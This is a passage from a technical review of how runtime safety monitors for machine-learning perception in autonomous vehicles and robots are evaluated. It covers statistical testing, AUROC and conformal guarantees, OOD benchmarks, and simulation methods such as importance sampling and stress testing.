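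The method reduces the amount of testing needed when there is strong prior evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies it to a vehicle's safety monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The assessor is 90 percent confident before testing that the monitor meets a very strict target, and wants to be 95 percent confident in a looser bound on its error rate. According to the paper's formula, showing an error rate below 1 in a million then takes about 750,000 decisions without an error, a quarter of the 3 million that the rule of three requires. With 50 percent prior confidence, it takes 2.9 million, almost as many as the rule of three. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the 90 percent prior confidence, which experts have to justify with tests, analyses and experience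 of comparable systems. Even with that confidence, showing an error rate below 1 in a billion would take more than 700 million decisions without an error.

A single error can undo this progress. Salako and Muhammad distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. Suppose the assessor's beliefs allow for a good monitor that never misses a danger and only raises occasional false alarms. One missed danger rules out that possibility, and in the worst case no number of further correct decisions can restore 95 percent confidence. The effect is less severe if there is evidence that even a good monitor makes both kinds of error at some minimum rate. After about 900 billion correct decisions and one error, the monitor would then need another 10 trillion correct decisions without an error to regain that confidence. Ignoring the type of error would reduce this requirement to about a thousandth, so an assessor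 who knows only the total number of errors can be far too optimistic even when using a conservative method.

The results also depend on the decisions being independent. Salako and Muhammad tested this with a model in which each outcome may influence the next. As correct decisions accumulated, worst-case confidence rose and then fell towards zero, because a long run without errors may only mean the vehicle stayed in easy conditions. Worst-case confidence was lower when the assessor had more doubt about independence.

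These bounds limit the share of all decisions in which a monitor raises a false alarm or misses a danger, but a monitor's detection capability is the share of dangers it catches. Because dangers are rare, a monitor can make few errors overall and still miss many of them. In one of Salako and Muhammad's illustrations, a monitor makes two errors of each kind in 50,000 decisions. If only 20 of those decisions required an intervention, the monitor caught 18 of them, and the test shows with 95 percent confidence only that it catches at least 72 percent of dangers. The 20 are also hard to count. When a monitor brakes and no collision follows, nobody can observe whether the braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what the vehicle would have done without it. Salako and Muhammad's model leaves out errors in that reconstruction.

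## Benchmark experiments on monitors

Most published figures on monitors come from benchmarks. Researchers run a trained network on a public labelled dataset, apply several monitors to its outputs and compare the monitors' scores. A benchmark can supply thousands of failures with little effort. However, the usual scores are not measures of detection capability, and a monitor often looks much worse when its scores are converted into one.

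### What the usual scores measure

Most monitors compute a suspicion score for each input and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but also rejects more correct outputs. The ROC curve plots the share of failures caught against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct output. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes a score with an AUROC of 0.5 as carrying no information about correctness.

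Another common metric is FPR95, the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95 percent of failures. Some researchers instead report the share of bad inputs the monitor accepts when it accepts 95 percent of the good ones, so readers have to check which version a paper uses.

The AUROC averages a monitor's performance over all thresholds, but a deployed monitor uses only one. The table shows the performance that a given AUROC would imply at particular thresholds if the scores of failures and of correct outputs followed bell curves of equal width.

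| AUROC | Failures caught at a 5% false-alarm rate | False-alarm rate when catching 95% | False-alarm rate when catching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 32% | 68% | 87% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 43% | 70% |
| 0.93 | 67% | 33% | 59% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 5% | 17% |

Real curves can differ a lot from this. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 might catch 90 percent of failures without a single false alarm, or catch none until it rejects a tenth of the correct outputs. The strictest false-alarm limits are also far outside the range that the AUROC describes well. Under the limit calculated earlier, a camera monitor is allowed only one false alarm in 360,000 images. At that limit, even a monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch only about a tenth of the failures, if the bell curves held that far out.

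The mix of test conditions also affects the AUROC. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) tests monitors on an image classifier whose error rate ranges from 24.7 percent on slightly brightened images to 93.0 percent under heavy impulse noise. On an even mix of those two conditions, a monitor that only recognises the noise would have an AUROC of 0.85, because the noisy images account for 79 percent of the failures and 8.5 percent of the correct outputs. Within either condition its AUROC would be 0.5, so it would not help a car that drove in only one of them.

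Two other scores are common. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of correct outputs accepted, so a monitor that guesses scores 0.5. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the error rates among the first output, the first two, and so on, when outputs are ranked from least to most suspicious. It rises with the function's own error rate, so it cannot be used to compare monitors of different functions. *ShiftGuard* (2026) also reports the error rate among the least suspicious 50, 70, 80 and 90 percent of outputs. These figures are more useful for a safety argument because each corresponds to a specific threshold.

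### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

In a typical OOD benchmark, researchers mix test images from the network's own dataset with images from elsewhere and measure how well a monitor tells them apart. The score does not depend on the network's answers, so it does not measure detection capability, as explained earlier.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign detector for European roads to explain where errors come from. A Chinese sign lies outside the detector's operational design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the detector may not have learned the sign because few training images show it. The detector may also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers trained it. An out-of-distribution monitor has a fair chance of flagging the Chinese sign, but much less chance of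 flagging a sign that was in the training data.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) measured how far the two tasks differ. The study paired each of three sets of small images (CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and SVHN) with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained objects outside the network's categories, three contained images with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained adversarial images, which an attacker has changed slightly to cause errors. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios.

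It was unclear which images counted as "unfamiliar". One network classified 94 percent of the original CIFAR10 images correctly, 80 percent at a brightness factor of 2, 55 percent at 3 and 38 percent at 4. A monitor that rejected every image at factor 2 would raise four false alarms for each misclassification it caught.

Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of where each image came from. In the scenarios with novel objects, its median detection capability was below 93 percent because it missed the network's errors on familiar images. In the scenarios with altered and adversarial images, it did worse and rejected many correct outputs.

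Even 93 percent overstates how well a detector would perform in service, because benchmarks contain far more unfamiliar images than most systems encounter. If half the images show novel objects and the network errs on 7.5 percent of the rest, a perfect OOD detector catches 93 percent of all failures. The same detector catches only 12 percent if 1 image in 100 shows a novel object.

Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, two based on the network's internal values and four on its outputs. Outside-the-Box, a box monitor, caught the most errors but did not stand out when they scored the monitors on detecting OOD images. They conclude that researchers should score monitors on how well they detect the monitored function's errors, and should include OOD images in the test.

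### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The runway experiment described earlier used three measures that Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, had defined for this purpose. Safety gain (SG) is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard (RH) is the hazard that remains, and availability cost (AC) is the useful performance lost because of the monitor. In the simplest version every error is equally hazardous, and the three are the shares of all inputs on which the monitor catches a failure, misses one or rejects a correct output. The function's failure rate is then SG + RH, and

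detection capability = SG / (SG + RH),

false-alarm rate = AC / (1 − SG − RH).

Converting safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost into the shares of failures caught and correct outputs rejected can change how a monitor is judged. In one experiment on CIFAR10 images, some with altered brightness, a monitor that read the classifier's internal features had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. It therefore caught 23 percent of the failures and rejected 23 percent of the correct outputs, the same as rejecting 23 percent of images at random. A monitor based on a separate network caught 57 percent of the failures and rejected 45 percent of the correct outputs.

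The general definitions also cover errors with different consequences. Engineers assign a safety value and a mission value to what happens after each output, and compare the system with and without the monitor. Guerin and colleagues did this for a simulated car with an emergency brake. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the researchers repeated the scene 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. The monitor checked image contrast and whether detections were consistent between frames, and any alarm stopped the car.

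The monitor looked good when scored on individual images, with a detection capability of 76 percent and a false-alarm rate of 9 percent. Over whole driving runs, however, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80 percent. One false alarm ended a run of up to 220 frames, so even a modest rate per image stopped most runs early. The simulation exaggerates the loss of driving time, since the car could not set off again. The accident figure is very uncertain because only about eight of the 53 runs led to an accident without the monitor.

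In another example from Guerin and colleagues, a drone has to choose an emergency landing site. The monitor scored 80 percent when they counted only the unsafe sites it rejected, but it removed only about a third of the hazard. False alarms were themselves a hazard for this system, because the monitor sometimes rejected a good site when no other was available, and the drone then came down by parachute wherever it happened to be.

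### The runway monitors one by one

Dario and colleagues report these measures for each runway monitor and every combination, so readers can see what each one contributed. The detector, a small network called YOLOv5-n, learned from 6,410 images of 22 runways. The ODD monitor applied fixed rules, while the other two learned from the detector's training images.

The OOD monitor, which checks the four image properties listed earlier, is a typical example of monitoring by input statistics. The developers fit a beta distribution to each property across the training images and mark the most extreme values, such as the outermost 1 percent. In operation, the monitor rejects any image that has a value in the marked range for at least one property.

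The box monitor uses the detector's internal values instead:

1. Run the detector on the training images and record the values in its last layer for each detection.
2. Discard the values that belong to wrong detections.
3. Sort the remaining values into clusters of similar ones.
4. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value in every dimension. These limits form a box.
5. In operation, raise an alarm if the values for a new detection fall outside every box.

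The second step comes from Guérin and colleagues, who noticed that a few misclassified training images can stretch a box far beyond the region where the network is right. In their 54 scenarios, leaving those images out raised the average detection capability of a box monitor from 75 to 77 percent. The gain was small but consistent, and precision fell very little.

The next table converts the results on the 2,212 ordinary test images, where the detector failed on 20.2 percent.

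| Monitors | Failures caught | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Box | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 37% | 34% | 19.5% |
| ODD + box | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| OOD + box | 35% | 25% | 18.0% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The OOD monitor was hardly better than chance, since it caught 20 percent of the failures while rejecting 19 percent of the correct outputs. The ODD monitor was only slightly better. The box monitor caught failures at more than twice the rate at which it rejected correct outputs, so it accounted for most of the separation between the two. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two raised the share of failures caught from 37 to 48 percent, but the system accepted fewer images, and those it accepted were no more reliable than before.

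Dario and colleagues say that the gains of the combined monitors nearly match the sum of the individual gains, and take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other. However, the individual shares of failures caught add up to 63 percent, while the combination caught 48 percent, slightly less than the 51 percent that three independent monitors would have caught. The monitors did catch some different failures, but so would three monitors that rejected images at random.

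The OOD monitor rejected 19 percent of images, more than its thresholds should produce. If it marks 1 percent of values as extreme for each of four properties, it should reject at most 4 percent of images like those it learned from, or 8 percent if it marks 1 percent at each end. The rate is probably higher because the 22 training runways do not represent the appearance of the 79 others.

#### Corrupted images

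Dario and colleagues then added five kinds of corruption at three strengths and tested the OOD and box monitors again. The table shows some of the results, listing the share of failures caught first and the share of correct outputs rejected second.

| Corruption | Detector's failure rate | OOD monitor: caught / rejected | Box monitor: caught / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small | 28% | 85% / 80% | 23% / 12% |
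| Fog, large | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Gaussian noise, small | 32% | 100% / 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Gaussian noise, large | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

In most of these conditions, the OOD monitor effectively switched the detector off. This is useful in heavy noise, where the detector is usually wrong, but in heavy fog it means losing mostly correct outputs. Dario and colleagues consider this loss acceptable because such corruptions are rare. Their argument holds if the pilot can land without the detector. Medium frosted blur is more worrying because it nearly doubled the detector's failure rate, yet the monitor rejected a smaller share of the wrong outputs than of the correct ones.

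The box monitor performed worst in heavy noise, where it was most needed, rejecting 46 percent of the correct outputs and only 6 percent of the wrong ones. A plausible reason is that it checks only the boxes that the detector draws, so it has no values to check when noise hides the runway and the detector draws nothing. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images before they reach the box monitor, and their results support that order.

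### Monitors that learn from failures

The monitors described so far learn what normal inputs or internal values look like. Developers can also train a monitor on examples of the function's failures. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built one for a detector that sometimes misses people. It works as follows:

1. Run the detector, YOLOv8, on about 64,000 labelled photographs that contain people. Label each photograph unsafe if the detector missed anyone and safe otherwise.
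2. For each photograph, record the detector's internal features and those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from unlabelled images.
3. Train two further networks to convert both sets of features into lists of 64 numbers. Treat the lists as arrows in space, and train the networks so that the arrows point the same way for safe photographs and in different directions for unsafe ones.
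4. On photographs kept aside for this purpose, choose the angle at which the monitor rejects 5 percent of the safe ones.
5. In operation, reject any image whose angle is larger.

DINO may capture a scene, such as a half-hidden person, that the detector's own features represent poorly. On 2,693 test photographs with 10,777 people, the detector alone found 64.3 percent of the people. In the images that the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5 percent. Rejecting images at random would have left the figure at 64.3 percent, so the monitor was picking out images on which the detector did worse. Three standard OOD methods, adapted to the same detector, reached only 65.1 to 65.5 percent. Their AUROCs were between 0.525 and 0.543, compared with 0.929 for the trained monitor.

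The OOD methods were at a disadvantage because their training data included no failures. A fairer comparison is with a simpler network trained on the same safe and unsafe labels but using only DINO's features. This network reached 69.1 percent.

These figures do not give the detection capability, which here is the share of unsafe images that the monitor rejects. If the scores were bell-shaped, an AUROC of 0.929 would mean that the monitor rejects about two thirds of unsafe images at the chosen threshold. It could also reject a large share of all images, because one missed person makes an image unsafe and the 5 percent limit applies only to safe images. Distant people count as much as near ones, as in the driving data discussed earlier.

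The advantage shrank on unfamiliar images. Across six new types, including sketches, paintings, tattoos and bad weather, the monitor raised the share of people found from 29.1 to 34.2 percent on average, compared with 32.8 percent for the best OOD method. In bad weather, the type most relevant to vehicles, the share rose from 66.1 to 71.4 percent. The average AUROC fell to 0.803. The paper's conclusion reports 85 percent for both familiar and novel images, but its results support this figure only for the familiar ones. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that running a second large network takes considerable time, which matters in a moving vehicle.

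#### Predicting conditions instead of errors

In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) trained a monitor to recognise conditions in which a machine-learning function performs badly. The function classifies speed-limit signs and is right on 98 percent of clean images. They applied every combination of five haze strengths and five blur strengths to 4,110 images, producing 25 degraded datasets with 102,750 images in total, and measured the classifier's accuracy on each dataset.

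In this experiment, accuracy determines what the car should do. Above 70 percent it drives normally, between 40 and 70 percent it slows down, and below 40 percent it stops or hands over to the driver. Fifteen datasets fell into the first group, seven into the second and three into the third. A second network, trained to assign single images to these groups, was right 92 percent of the time.

This links the monitor's output to a reaction, which few benchmarks do. But the 92 percent does not measure detection capability, because every image in a dataset carries the same label, whether or not the classifier read that sign correctly. A monitor that matched every label would therefore still accept datasets in which up to 30 percent of the signs are misread. A monitor that always answered "normal" would be right 60 percent of the time. Vardal and colleagues also shuffled the images before splitting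 them into training and test sets, which made the test easier because the same sign could appear in both sets with different degrees of haze.

They stress that the choice of groups affects the errors. Different limits could make the monitor miss more high-risk outputs or raise more false warnings. For video, they suggest requiring several high-risk images before a warning, which would reduce false warnings but delay the reaction.

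### Choosing the threshold

Many benchmark results depend on a better threshold than an engineer could set. For monitors that needed a threshold, Guérin and colleagues used the one with the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Finding that threshold requires labelled failures, and the best threshold for one mix of images may be poor for another.

A simpler approach sets the threshold using only normal data and accepts a fixed share of false alarms, which was 5 percent for Zimmermann and colleagues. They kept the same threshold for the new types of image, as a deployed system would have to, so the false-alarm rate on those images could be quite different from 5 percent.

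A monitor that judges inputs in groups needs a batch size as well as a threshold. SafeML is a family of methods that use statistical distances to compare the distribution of a batch of recent inputs with that of the training data. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues propose a procedure for setting both the batch size and the threshold. They tested it on a classifier trained on simulated driving data with safe, moderate and dangerous driver profiles.

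They chose the batch size with a power analysis, which estimates how many samples a statistical test needs to detect a difference of a given size. The analysis gave a minimum of 91 samples, so they added a margin of about 30 percent and collected 120, or four seconds of data at 30 frames a second. To set the threshold, they measured the distance between the training data and the test inputs that the classifier got wrong. By one measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, misclassified inputs were on average 0.083 from the training data and correctly classified ones 0.019. They started with the distance of the misclassified inputs as the threshold and raised it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation, counting correct and false alarms at each step.

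With moderate drivers, most of the distance measures had a suitable threshold. With dangerous drivers, the balance between correct and false alarms was much worse. The test was also lenient, because a batch counted as failed only if the classifier got all 120 inputs wrong, and as good if it got 80 percent right. Batches in between did not count, though many of them would worry an engineer. The 120 consecutive frames are also not independent samples, so the power analysis probably underestimates how many are needed.

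In a second experiment with traffic signs, the distances completely separated correct from incorrect classifications. Most of the incorrect ones were signs of a type that Farhad and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data, so detecting them is closer to an OOD test than to finding ordinary errors. Detection also has to wait four seconds for a batch to fill, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 56 metres in that time. SafeML is therefore better suited to detecting a change in conditions than to catching a single missed pedestrian.

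### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal methods set a threshold with a guaranteed maximum false-alarm rate, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Suppose developers record the highest suspicion score from each of a robot's 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the fifth-highest of these scores. The highest score from a further successful run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5 percent. In general, with n calibration runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest.

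Using the highest score of each run matters because a monitor checks many times during a run, and those checks are not independent. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore calibrates on whole runs, so the limit applies to a false alarm at any point in a successful run. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a conformal threshold but lacks the full guarantee because it leaves out the correction for the finite number of runs, so it treats its error level as approximate.

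*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states the guarantee as a limit on the probability of a false alarm during a successful run under familiar conditions. The guarantee sets no minimum on the share of failures caught. A monitor that assigned random scores would meet the same 5 percent limit and catch about 5 percent of the failures.

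Developers can instead calibrate on failures. If they have 99 failed runs and set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, the monitor misses the next failure with a probability of at most 5 percent. This guarantee covers detection capability but not the false-alarm rate, and it requires enough failures of the kind that will occur in service. It no longer holds if the developers retrain the function.

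Even the false-alarm guarantee holds only on average. If a fifth of runs take place at night, a monitor with a 5 percent limit could raise false alarms on 1 percent of daytime runs and 21 percent of night runs. The limit also averages over the possible sets of calibration runs, and an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter version, which requires the limit to hold with a stated confidence over the calibration data. For 99 calibration runs and 95 percent confidence, the standard calculation raises the threshold from the fifth-highest score to the second-highest.

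#### When conditions change

All these guarantees need exchangeability, which means that the order of the calibration and future runs doesn't affect their joint probability. A change in weather, camera or task breaks this condition. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that the error limit rises from α to α + ρ if the new distribution differs from the old one by at most ρ in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions assign to any event. With a limit of 5 percent and a ρ of 0.2, up to 25 percent of successful runs could trigger a false alarm. Small changes weaken the guarantee only slightly, but for camera images nobody knows ρ in advance.

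*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) reports results for a language model that answers ten-option questions by returning a set of options. A conformal threshold should ensure that the set omits the right answer at most 10 percent of the time. With a fixed threshold, the set omitted it 12.6 percent of the time under unchanged conditions and 48.6 percent after a harmful shift towards philosophy questions. A method that kept adjusting its threshold held the rate at 10.7 percent, but only by returning almost nine of the ten options on average. A vehicle monitor that limited omissions in the same way might reject nearly everything. The adjustment also requires the right answers during operation, which are seldom available in a car.

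Developers can instead monitor whether the conditions for the guarantee still hold. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) compares such a test to a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that new scores will look unusual. The bets are fair as long as nothing has changed, so the probability that the gambler's wealth reaches 100 units is at most 1 percent, no matter how long the monitor runs. This prevents false alarms from accumulating over months. However, the test detects changes in the inputs rather than failures of the function.

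### Where the best monitors stand in 2026

Monitor performance varies widely between tasks. The network's own confidence is a strong signal for well-calibrated classifiers of everyday photographs, where *SpatialUQ* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.913 to 0.923. On 25,596 chest X-rays, the confidence of a different network had an AUROC of 0.401, so wrong answers tended to receive higher confidence than right ones. Entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities, scored 0.177. A combination of several signals reached 0.832, slightly above the 0.813 of an ensemble of five networks.

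The entropy score is informative despite its AUROC of 0.177, because reversing it would give 0.823. Much of the combined monitor's success may therefore come from learning that this network tends to be more confident when it fails, which the developers could discover only with labelled failures.

Monitors for robots are generally weaker. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested five OOD methods on a robot control model that completed 40 percent of its tasks. Their balanced accuracy was 0.54 to 0.64 on familiar tasks and 0.55 to 0.70 on new ones, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), monitors that read the control model's internal values performed best overall, and a very simple one did about as well as slower, more complex ones.

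Robotics researchers have gone further than most in scoring how early monitors give warnings. *ReAP* (2026) uses a measure that rewards early warnings and penalises missed failures and false alarms. However, a monitor that warns early on average can still miss some failures, so the average does not establish coverage.

Published results are also hard to compare. Ferreira and colleagues found conflicting results across the literature. In an earlier benchmark by members of the same group, several monitors that had done well in their original papers gave unsatisfactory results.

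On familiar images, the trained monitor for missed people is among the strongest of these monitors. Its estimated detection capability is about 67 percent when it rejects 5 percent of safe images, which would just exceed the 60 percent that hardware engineers call low diagnostic coverage. On the unfamiliar images, its estimated detection capability is about 33 percent. To catch 99 percent of the failures on familiar images, the monitor would have to reject about 60 percent of the images in which the detector had found everyone.

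## Simulation: searching for failures and testing function and monitor together

In a simulator, the vehicle keeps moving after a missed detection, so engineers can follow the error through tracking, planning and braking and see whether it ends in a collision. They can also see what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, which is impossible in benchmarks that use stored images. Simulation also lets them create conditions that are rare on the road, and repeat a run exactly with a single change, such as switching the monitor on.

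A collision risk calculated from a detector's measured error rates can be wrong if the calculation treats those rates as exact. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) tested a car with automatic emergency braking in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In 500 approaches at constant speed, the researchers measured how often the car's detector found the obstacle at each distance. They then let the car brake automatically. It crashed 330 times, which puts the true chance of a collision between 62 and 70 percent. A model that treated the measured detection rates as exact never predicted a range containing the true figure, while one that allowed for errors in those rates always did.

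### Searching for failures

The simplest search is a parameter sweep, in which engineers vary a few conditions in steps and simulate every combination, but this soon becomes too slow. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann studied an uncrewed aircraft that steers itself along the centreline of a runway. Each simulated run took about three minutes, so testing every combination of ten values for each of four conditions would have taken 500 hours. They instead fitted a statistical model to the completed runs and used it to choose the next one. The model predicts how far the aircraft will stray under untested conditions, and the search concentrates on conditions where that prediction is close to the acceptable limit, so most runs help to locate the boundary of acceptable performance.

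Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm that disturbs the system at every time step and is rewarded for causing a collision through disturbances that are as likely as possible. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied it to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the algorithm adds errors to that vehicle's position as the truck perceives it. The algorithm is penalized for unlikely errors and for runs without a collision, especially if the vehicles stayed far apart. They also tried a generative model, repeatedly retraining it on the 30 percent of runs with the narrowest gaps.

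With errors drawn at random, 2,000 runs produced no collision. After 1,000 training runs each, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 95 percent of 300 runs and the generative model in 3 percent. Both methods choose errors that cause collisions, so neither figure is a failure probability. The 2,000 random runs support a natural collision rate below 0.15 percent, so even the generative model produced collisions at least twenty times as often as random errors would. Adaptive stress testing needed far less likely errors than the generative model did, and it can settle on a single pattern of failure. Avoiding four of the generative model's nine collisions would have required braking harder than the truck could, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

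The error model is described as an upper bound, so a truck whose sensor errors stay within it should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This claim is doubtful because the model draws a new error at each time step, while a real detector can misplace a vehicle in the same direction for several seconds.

### From failures to a failure probability

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, call the search for individual failures falsification, which corresponds to the debug testing described earlier. Random simulation can estimate how likely failure is, but it may take billions of runs if the probability is around 1 in a billion. Importance sampling makes dangerous runs more common and then corrects for having done so. If a run τ has probability p(τ) in real use and q(τ)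 in the modified simulation, it receives the weight w(τ) = p(τ)/q(τ), and the estimate from N runs is

P(failure) ≈ (1/N) · Σ w(τᵢ) · 1[run i fails].

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in 1 of 100,000 runs, and the car crashes in a tenth of those runs. The failure probability is 1 in a million, so it would take about 100 million random runs to see 100 crashes. If engineers force the cut-in to happen in half of the runs, they see about 100 crashes in 2,000 runs. Each crash has a weight of 1/50,000, and the formula again gives a failure probability of 1 in a million.

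The saving depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. Suppose the car also brakes for the shadows of certain bridges, causing a rear-end collision in 1 of 100,000 runs. Only about 1,000 of the 2,000 runs are ordinary, so there is a 99 percent chance that the engineers never see this crash. If they miss it, they would report a crash rate of 1 in a million when the true rate is 11 in a million.

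A confidence bound has to allow for such surprises. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one for weighted runs. For N runs and a confidence of 1 − β, they add to the estimate a term for the scatter of the results and a further term,

7 · ln(2/β) · W / (3(N − 1)),

where W is the largest weight that any run can have. In the example, W is 2 because half of the runs are ordinary. At 95 percent confidence the bound is then about 1 in 116, which is weaker than the 1 in 670 that 2,000 random runs without a crash would support. In a cruise-control simulation with more frequent failures, Dietrich and colleagues found a real advantage. Reducing the error of their bound to a tenth took about ten times as many runs, compared with about a hundred times for random sampling. Importance sampling is therefore good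 at measuring dangers that engineers have already found, but to show that there are no others they still need a large number of ordinary runs.

Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. Engineers first estimate how often two cars come within, say, ten metres of each other, then how often those runs lead to a gap of five metres, and so on down to contact. If there are six stages, each with a probability of one in ten, the probability of contact is one in a million. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar techniques, but they see scenarios with many variables as a key limitation. Importance sampling has the same weakness. According to Delecki and colleagues, the variance of its estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of variables.

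### A crash rate for an open-source driving system

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, set out a complete procedure for estimating a crash rate, and *Part II* (2026) applies it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The steps are:

1. Build simulated traffic from recordings of real drivers. Give each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while.
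2. Adjust the rates of these human errors until the mix of crash types resembles real crash statistics.
3. At each time step, list what every nearby vehicle might do. Multiply the probability of each manoeuvre by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash with the car under test.
4. Pick the vehicle with the highest total and make its dangerous manoeuvres more likely. Leave the other vehicles as they are.
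5. Weight each run as in the formula above and average the results.

The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. Autoware then drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated test site, which took 936 hours. Autoware's estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

Liu and colleagues say their method reduces the simulation needed by "orders of magnitude", but they don't count the runs. At Autoware's crash rate, ordinary simulation would take about 33,000 miles to produce 100 crashes. For a car as safe as a human driver, it would take 33 million miles, so the method would avoid much more simulation for a safer car than for one running Autoware.

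The crash rate has several limitations. The simulation matches Michigan's data partly because the researchers calibrated its traffic to crash statistics. In the third step, they estimate the chance of a crash from a model of human driving, so the search may miss situations that are difficult only for a machine. An earlier paper on the same simulator, *TeraSim* (2025), reported 4.16 crashes per thousand miles for Autoware, "about 2,000 times" the human rate. The later paper's multiple is half as large, mostly because the human rate used for comparison rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles.

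The most important limitation for a learned function is that Liu and colleagues bypassed perception and gave Autoware the true positions of all objects, so they measured its decisions but not its detector. The average also doesn't show the large differences between situations. In separate tests with set scenarios, Autoware hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79 percent of 33 cases, but hit nobody in 50 cases at a crosswalk.

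### A better driver with a less effective monitor

Engineers can measure coverage directly with exact replay. Terrosi and colleagues did this in CARLA, in the experiment mentioned earlier on how coverage depends on the controller. The controller was a single neural network that turned sensor data into driving commands, saved at five stages of training. The monitor, which used a lidar and no machine learning, stayed the same throughout. It estimated the distance and relative speed of objects ahead from two successive scans, and braked if the car came too close to stop.

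Combining 150 trips, four levels of traffic and four random seeds gave 2,400 scenarios. Each controller first drove all of them without the monitor, until it crashed or arrived. The researchers recorded its commands and replayed them with the monitor running. They only logged the monitor's alarms until two seconds before the recorded crash, then let it brake the car. Earlier braking on a false alarm could have kept the car from reaching the hazard.

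Because of the two-second window, coverage depends partly on how quickly the monitor reacts. At its top speed of 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels 28 metres in two seconds. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes about 12 metres, which leaves the monitor 16 metres, or 1.1 seconds, to recognise a stationary obstacle and start braking. If it takes longer, the car hits the obstacle and Terrosi and colleagues count a miss.

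The choice of warning signal matters for the same reason. In the truck simulations by Warner and colleagues, the predicted time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds an average of 2.24 seconds before impact. The braking needed to avoid the collision did not exceed the truck's braking capacity until 0.23 seconds before impact. A monitor that relied on the second signal would have detected these collisions too late to prevent any of them.

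The table shows the results for two of the four traffic levels, with crashes per kilometre.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic traffic:** crashes without monitor | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Coverage | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Crashes with monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |
| **Twice as many vehicles:** crashes without monitor | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
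| Coverage | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Crashes with monitor | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.204 |

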